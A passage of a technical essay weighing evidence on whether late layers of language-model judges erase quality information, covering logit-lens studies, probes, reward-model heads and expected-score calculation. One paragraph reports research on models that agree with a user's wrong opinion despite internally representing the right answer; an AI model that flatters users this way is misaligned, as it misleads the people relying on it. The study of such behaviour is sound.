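Raising the logit of one digit can hide the difference between a weak 4 and a strong 4 in the output, even though the difference remains in the hidden state. Suppose three answers have the logits for the digits 3, 4 and 5 shown in the table, and the late layers then raise the logit of "4" by different amounts.

| Answer | Logits for 3, 4 and 5 | Expected score before | Added to "4" | Expected score after | Logit of "5" minus logit of "3" |
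|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5, 2, 0.5 | 3.79 | 6 | 3.999 | −1.0 |
| Second | 0.5, 2, 1.5 | 4.21 | 6 | 4.001 | 1.0 |
| Third | 0.9, 2, 1.1 | 4.04 | 2 | 4.009 | 0.2 |

The judge prints "4" for all three answers, both before and after the late updates. The expected scores start well apart, but the updates squeeze them into a range of 0.01. The updates also reverse the order of the second and third answers, because the third receives a smaller boost and its slight lean towards "5" now counts for more. If the third answer received the same boost as the first two, the expected scores would still move closer together, but these three would keep their original order.

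The last column is the same before and after. Subtracting the logit of "3" from the logit of "5" at the last layer recovers the original ranking of the three answers, so the late layers haven't erased it.

Suppression could remove more information. If the late layers pushed "3" and "5" down to the same very low logit for every answer, the digit logits would no longer contain the difference between them. That difference could remain only in directions that don't affect those logits, where a probe might find it. However, late layers don't always sharpen the prediction. Lad and colleagues found that logit-lens predictions became less confident in the final layers of some Pythia models, which would spread the probability over more tokens.

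### Right answers that later layers overturn

In some cases the late layers do replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) asked language models to classify texts after showing them examples with systematically wrong labels. In a toy version of the task, every vegetable might be labelled "sport". The researchers used the logit lens to read the models' answers at each layer and compared them with the answers from runs on correctly labelled examples.

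Accuracy was similar in the early layers of both runs, then diverged at what the researchers call a critical layer. For GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this was between layers 13 and 14 on nearly all datasets. The next table gives GPT-J's average accuracy on 14 datasets when the researchers switched off different parts of the network after layer 16.

| Parts switched off after layer 16 | Wrong example labels | Correct example labels |
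|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 65.5 |
| All layers | 47.7 | 64.0 |
| Attention heads only | 47.6 | 64.5 |
| Feed-forward networks only | 38.0 | 65.8 |

Attention in the late layers caused nearly all of the harm that arose there. Halawi and colleagues traced much of it to heads that attend to earlier examples and copy their false labels, so the late layers were adding new, misleading information. The same layers made little difference when the labels were correct, which means the harm wasn't a general effect of preparing the output.

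Wrong labels also substantially affected the middle layers. They lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 28 points with the full network and by 16 points with everything after layer 16 switched off, so more than half of the drop had already occurred by that layer. In the larger GPT-NeoX, switching off the late layers raised accuracy with wrong labels by only 0.9 points, which is less than the standard error.

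Later studies have found the same pattern in some models but not in others. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, gave the right answer almost 100 per cent of the time at layers 9 to 11, as measured by the logit lens. With misleading labels, accuracy fell to zero by layer 14. But it also fell to 49 per cent in the control condition, so misleading labels can't explain the whole decline. Patching five layers together, including layers 7, 9 and 10, recovered 89 per cent of the gap between the two conditions. The misleading labels therefore seem to start overriding the right answer well before the logit lens can show it.

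A model may agree with a user who is wrong, which allows another test of this view. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares prompts in which the user states a right or a wrong opinion, using 200 pairs for each of three models. If the late layers overrode a correct answer, the difference between the two kinds of prompt would peak in the middle layers and then shrink. In Llama-3.1-70B, the largest of the three models, the difference was greatest at the final layer.

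Of these cases, letter counting is the most like rating, because the answer is a digit. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, probes found the correct count inside the models, while the feed-forward part of the final layer removed about 7.5 per cent of the right answer's probability. A shift of that size could easily change the order of two expected scores from a model used as a judge, but it would change the printed digit only when two digits were already close in probability.

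### Whether ratings fit the pattern

"Middle" covers very different depths in these studies. Skean and colleagues' best embeddings often came from about halfway through the network, Yan's sums became readable at about 60 per cent of depth, and Gurnee and colleagues' workspace extends to 92 per cent. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, cite that workspace as ending at 80 per cent. Lai and colleagues' judges agreed best with people at layers in roughly the upper third of the network. That peak falls inside the workspace but well above the depth Skean and colleagues would have expected. If any layer between 35 and 92 per cent of depth counts as the middle, almost every curve with a late drop fits the account.

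A larger problem is that the account depends on content and the next token being different. They differ in Skean and colleagues' tasks, where the next word of a text has little to do with its topic, and in the citrus test, where "edly" has nothing to do with oranges. At a judge's score position, the score is both the content and the next token, so the account gives no reason to expect a decline there.

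Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. At the point just before the answer, they compared the lens's ranking of ten candidates with the ranking in the model's final logits. The two rankings agreed more closely towards the end of the workspace, as one would expect if the late layers expressed the model's earlier choice instead of replacing it. This doesn't show that the choice was good, and naming a sport has no right answer that could be lost.

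The trained probes allow a more direct test. This view predicts that they should become less accurate in late layers at positions where the next token isn't a verdict. Maiya and colleagues read their probes at such a position and found no clear drop in accuracy near the output. The probes of Xie, Zhao and colleagues showed no clear drop there either.

The patching results for single ratings and for Themis suggested that late layers may also do more than prepare a judgment for output. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest the same, since their models were still choosing between options in the second half of the layers. If choosing the digit is part of the evaluation, there may be no boundary between the layers that evaluate and the layers that format the output.

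The results on ratings fit sharpening better than a general loss of content. If late layers mainly promote one digit by varying amounts, combining layers should improve the ranking of answers that received the same digit, but rarely improve the choice of digit. LAGER's ablation showed this pattern for Mistral-7B. This evidence is indirect, because Lai and colleagues didn't measure how much each layer promoted each digit.

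## What is lost between the last hidden state and the printed digit

After the middle layers, a model can lose a judgment in the late layers, at the unembedding matrix, or when it picks one digit. Only a loss in the late layers would count as overwriting, and most of the measured losses occur after those layers.

### From a middle layer to the last hidden state

In their yes-or-no task on images, Fedzechkina and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on hidden states and on logits. Many of their images are computer-generated scenes of three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders, some of them blurred or speckled with noise. A typical question was whether there was a blue sphere. Linear probes then tried to predict the target's colour, the type of noise and its strength from readings taken as the model was about to answer. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

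| What the probe reads | Target colour, accuracy (chance 0.12) | Type of noise, accuracy (chance 0.33) | Strength of noise, error (guessing 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the best layer | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| "Yes" and "no" logits at every layer (tuned lens) | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" and "no" logits at the last layer | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Last-layer logits of more tokens, two per layer of the model | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

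The best hidden state consistently came from an intermediate layer, but the last layer typically did about as well. This is evidence against the idea that preparing the output erases information. If preparing to print one word cleared the residual stream, details that don't affect that word should be lost first, but they were still there. The same was true of evaluation, where the probes that Xie, Zhao and colleagues trained on rubric-based verdicts did as well at the last layer as in the middle.

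The image task is still very different from rating, which requires working out whether an answer is good rather than perceiving a colour. Late layers might preserve perceptual information while damaging information that the model has to work out.

Fedzechkina and colleagues also used the tuned lens to test the logits of single inner layers. These almost always predicted significantly worse than the last layer's logits, so an inner layer's logits aren't generally more informative. This doesn't refute LAGER, which uses the plain logit lens, because the tuned lens is trained to imitate the final output and its inner-layer logits were therefore unlikely to predict better than that output.

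In the table, adding more logits from the last layer helped the probe more than adding "yes" and "no" logits from the other layers. The probe identified the colour 14 per cent of the time with the last layer's "yes" and "no" logits, 62 per cent with that pair from every layer, and 85 per cent with equally many logits from the last layer alone. So a researcher who finds that five digit logits contain too little information about an answer might do just as well by recording more of the last layer's logits, without using the middle layers.

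The last layer's "yes" and "no" logits also lost most of the information about noise, although noise often changed the model's answer from "yes" to "no". An error of 0.78 in predicting noise from these two logits is only modestly better than guessing, but the paper describes noise as highly predictable from them. A linear probe may have missed a curved relation between the logits and the noise's strength.

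In the study's tests on photographs, the tuned lens often gave "yes" a high probability in the middle layers even under heavy noise, and the probability fell towards the output. If the object is present, this could be overwriting, with later layers replacing a right answer with a wrong one. But the middle layers may also give "yes" a high probability because the noise has not affected their result yet. Telling these explanations apart would require checking whether the probability of "yes" is also high in the middle layers when the object is absent.

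### From the last hidden state to the digit logits

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* compares four ways to score a single answer:

- the rating from 1 to 10 that the judge prints after writing feedback
- the expected score on a scale from 0 to 10, from a prompt that asks only for the number
- the probability of "yes" when the prompt asks whether the answer is good
- a linear probe trained on answers labelled good or bad

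The table gives the average correlation with reference ratings on seven sets of single ratings, and the average accuracy on ten sets of answer pairs. The reference labels come partly from people and partly from GPT-4.

| Judge and task | Printed rating | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, single ratings | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 14B, single ratings | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
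| Phi-4, pairs | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 14B, pairs | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The researchers conclude that probes recover information about quality when the output probabilities are poorly calibrated. Their main example is Qwen3 14B, whose expected scores correlate with the reference ratings at only 0.29, compared with 0.48 for the probe's scores. This would be a loss between the hidden state and the digit logits. The result is not specific evidence about middle layers, because the researchers identify the probed layer only as "layer *l*", without giving its number.

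I doubt that the gap between the probe and the expected score shows a loss inside the model. The probability of "yes" comes from the same model's final logits, needs no training, and does nearly as well as the probe on single ratings and equally well on pairs. So the information does reach the output when the model is asked a yes-or-no question. The probe and the expected score also used different prompts. The probe's hidden states came from a prompt that asks for four separate ratings, so the probe didn't read the state that produced the poor digit probabilities.

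The number 10 may explain much of the problem. Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the model writes "10" as "1" followed by "0". The study's formula uses the probabilities of the next token only. If a judge gives an excellent answer a 60 per cent chance of a 10 and a 40 per cent chance of a 9, its expected score should be 9.6. But if the probability of "1" counts towards a score of 1, the result is

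$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 9 = 4.2,$$

which is lower than the score of a mediocre answer that is certain to get a 6.

The tokenizers of Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 keep "10" whole, unlike Qwen's, and this may explain why the results differ between models. On pairs, the three Qwen judges did much worse with the expected score (0.57 to 0.71) than with the probability of "yes" (0.78 to 0.80), while Phi-4, Llama 3.3 70B and Selene-1, which is built on Llama, did better with the expected score. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3 32B scored 0.47 with the expected score and 0.91 with the probability of "yes". The tokenizer explanation is a conjecture, because the paper doesn't explain how it handled "10", but repeating the test on a scale from 0 to 9 would show whether it is right.

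If the conjecture is right, the logits contained the quality information and the formula extracted it incorrectly. That would also weaken the case that badly calibrated digit probabilities explain LAGER's gains, because Mukherjee and Sitaram cite this study as support for that explanation. LAGER's results would be unaffected, because its scales stop at 5 or 9.

The probe added almost nothing for Phi-4, whose digits the formula could handle properly. The researchers also had 22 language models answer 1,000 prompts and compared each judge's ranking of the answers with GPT-5 Mini's. Phi-4's rank correlation was 0.38 using printed ratings, 0.42 using expected scores and 0.43 using the better of two probes. The probe did worse than the expected score on single ratings, but the researchers point out that training on good-or-bad labels pushes its scores towards the extremes, which lowers this kind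 of correlation.

Prometheus did not follow prompts that asked for only a number or only "yes" or "no", so its output probabilities were useless. A probe of its hidden states still chose the better answer in 73 per cent of pairs. The probe recovered information that the logits lacked, but only because the model's next token was not going to be a rating.

Gulati and Wunder's comparison of probes with final probabilities showed that losses occur at this stage. But their size depends on the judge, and a poor expected score can also result from the method used to compute it.

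### How many dimensions a rating needs

Mukherjee and Sitaram describe a judge's output as a low-dimensional projection of a richer internal state. They measure this with the *effective rank*, which counts the directions that account for most of the variation. They use the participation ratio, whose usual form is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. Three directions with equal variance give a rank of 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5. They report an effective rank of about 2 to 4, and only weak alignment with human preference.

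The probabilities on a five-point scale can vary in at most four independent ways, because adding the same amount to all five digit logits leaves them unchanged. A perfect judge of overall quality would need only one, so the low rank doesn't by itself show that a judgment was lost. For the same reason, a higher rank isn't necessarily an improvement. Mukherjee and Sitaram list an internal repair that raises the rank from 2.95 to 3.5, but they don't give a figure for how that repair affects agreement with people.

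The weak alignment is more worrying because it suggests that much of the variation reaching the output has little to do with what people value. The unembedding matrix may read the wrong directions, or the judge's preference may already be biased in the middle of the network. The effective rank can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Reward models have no digit to round

A reward model replaces the unembedding matrix with a *scalar head*, a single vector $w$ that turns the last hidden state into a score:

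$$r = w \cdot h_L + b$$

The score is a real number, so rounding to a digit can't cause any loss. The large gap Mukherjee and Sitaram found between the best layer (0.355) and the scalar head (0.055) therefore looks like strong evidence of erasure.

But they compared the head with a middle layer, not with a probe on the last hidden state. If such a probe also reached about 0.35, the late layers would have kept the preference and the head would have lost it. The result supports erasure by the late layers only if that probe also does badly.

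The head's correlation of 0.055 is also surprisingly low for models trained to predict human preferences. Mukherjee and Sitaram don't name the dataset they used. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) tested two reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, on a curated set of answer pairs. The models preferred the right answer in 93.5 and 94.2 per cent of the pairs. Mukherjee and Sitaram's nine reward models include versions of both, so the low correlation probably reflects unusually difficult data, and the gap between the head and the best layer may be much smaller on other data.

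Nadaf also projected the hidden state at every layer onto $w$, the reward-model equivalent of a logit lens. For each of about 695 pairs, he recorded the depth at which the difference between the preferred and the rejected answer first reached half its final size. The average depth was 0.90 to 0.93 of the way through Skywork-Reward, depending on the type of pair, and 0.64 to 0.78 for ArmoRM. If the middle layers of Skywork-Reward had held a strong preference along the head's direction and the late layers had weakened it, the difference would have reached half its final size much earlier.

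However, the depth of 0.90 may be too late an estimate, because Nadaf's formula doesn't normalise the inner states. Hidden states tend to grow with depth, so the difference can keep growing long after the ranking of the answers is fixed. The projection also misses any preference encoded in other directions, which a probe on a middle layer might find. Nadaf's results make late damage along the head's own direction less likely for Skywork-Reward, but they don't rule out a better judgment elsewhere in the hidden state.

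### From the digit logits to one digit

The clearest losses occur when a judge reduces its digit probabilities to a single number. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Each judge rated every answer ten times at a sampling temperature of 0.7. Even for the most consistent judges, only 70 to 80 per cent of the ratings matched the answer's most frequent rating, and for the least consistent, 40 to 50 per cent did.

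The ratings were also bunched near the top. On the ten-point scale, preferred answers often averaged above 8, and Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 gave even rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Ties were therefore common. On the five-point scale, Llama 70B rated both answers the same in 42.5 per cent of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 69 per cent. The ten-point scale reduced these figures to 27.1 and 33.8 per cent.

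An expected score from the last layer removes most of these ties without any help from the middle layers. Suppose a judge assigns the following probabilities to two answers:

| Answer | P("7") | P("8") | P("9") | Most probable digit | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 8 | 7.80 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 8 | 8.10 |

If the judge always prints its most probable digit, the two answers tie. If it samples one digit for each answer, they tie 52.5 per cent of the time, the second answer wins 36.5 per cent of the time and the first wins 11 per cent. The expected score always puts the second answer ahead. It is the average that the sampled ratings would approach over repeated draws from these probabilities, so it also removes the sampling noise.

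This works fully only if the judge gives its score immediately. In the sampling experiment, the judges wrote feedback before each rating, and different feedback can lead to different digit probabilities, so some of the disagreement between the ten ratings arose before the score position. An expected score taken after one sampled piece of feedback would still vary between runs. The ten-point prompt may also have added confusion, since the published version specifies an integer between 1 and 5 but includes a rubric that runs to 10.

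On the ten sets of answer pairs, switching from printed ratings to expected scores raised accuracy from 0.76 to 0.80 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.78 to 0.82 for Selene-1, with printed ties broken at random. The prompts also differed, so avoiding ties may not explain the whole gain, but the gain involved no inner layer. LAGER's expected-score baseline is important because comparing a middle-layer score only with a printed digit would lead us to credit the middle layers with a gain like this.

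The expected scores of Llama and Selene-1 were also bunched together, but they ranked pairs better than the more spread-out scores of the Qwen judges. Bunching does little harm to a ranking unless the scores are rounded.

Removing sampling noise doesn't correct a biased preference, though. Mukherjee and Sitaram had six judges compare pairs from four benchmarks. Taking the majority of five sampled verdicts raised accuracy only from 56.8 to 58.1 per cent. Prompting the judges to ignore length and position gave 61.7 per cent, and a probe trained on 256 labels gave 68.2. The probe's lead came from the two benchmarks where length strongly predicts the label. If a judge prefers the longer answer with 90 per cent probability, almost any majority vote will favour that answer, and so will the judge's expected score.

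### A comparison that would separate the losses

To measure how much disappears at each stage, one could take a large set of answers with human ratings and run a judge on each of them once, with a prompt that asks only for the digit. From that single run, the researcher would save a middle hidden state, the last hidden state, the digit logits and the printed digit. The next step is to train the same kind of regression on each of the first three, with the same answers for training and the same ones for testing. The results might look like this (the correlations are invented):

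| Reading | Correlation with human ratings | Drop from the row above | What the drop measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the middle state | 0.60 | | |
| Probe on the last hidden state | 0.59 | 0.01 | Erased by late layers |
| Probe on the digit logits | 0.50 | 0.09 | Unread by the output matrix |
| Expected score | 0.46 | 0.04 | Poorly calibrated probabilities |
| Printed digit | 0.43 | 0.03 | Rounded off |

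The late layers caused 0.01 of the 0.17 gap between the first and last rows, but someone who compared only those two rows might attribute the whole gap to the late layers.

For a fair comparison, the researcher has to choose the middle layer on separate answers. The probe on the digit logits should also receive the expected score as an input, because a linear regression on logits can't reproduce the softmax. The hidden states have thousands of entries and the logits only five, so with few labels the probe on the logits may do better just because it has fewer weights to fit. Repeating the test with increasing numbers of labels would show whether this is happening. With enough labels, a linear probe on the normalised last state can't do worse than one on the raw digit logits, since those logits are linear functions of that state.

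Training a probe on the middle and last states together would also help. If that probe beat one trained on the last state alone, the late layers would have made some useful information harder to read, even if the middle state was no better by itself.

Fedzechkina and colleagues ran most of this comparison, but their study concerns the contents of images. Mukherjee and Sitaram cover far more judges than anyone else discussed here, and they gave several kinds of reader the same number of labels. Their main results, however, don't include separate probes on a middle state, the last state and the final logits. Their "final-only" reader got 58.2 per cent of LLMBar's adversarial pairs right, but another passage in their appendix seems to describe the same figure as the middle layers' contribution. That result therefore can't replace the missing comparison, and it's unclear how much the middle layers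 added to the combined reader.

Among the studies considered here, Xie, Zhao and colleagues come closest to measuring this loss in the evaluation of answers. They probed every layer of one judge and collected its log-probabilities and written verdicts for the same questions. The main thing missing is a small regression fitted to the "Yes" and "No" logits with the same labels as the probe, which would show how much of the probe's lead comes from information that the logits lack.
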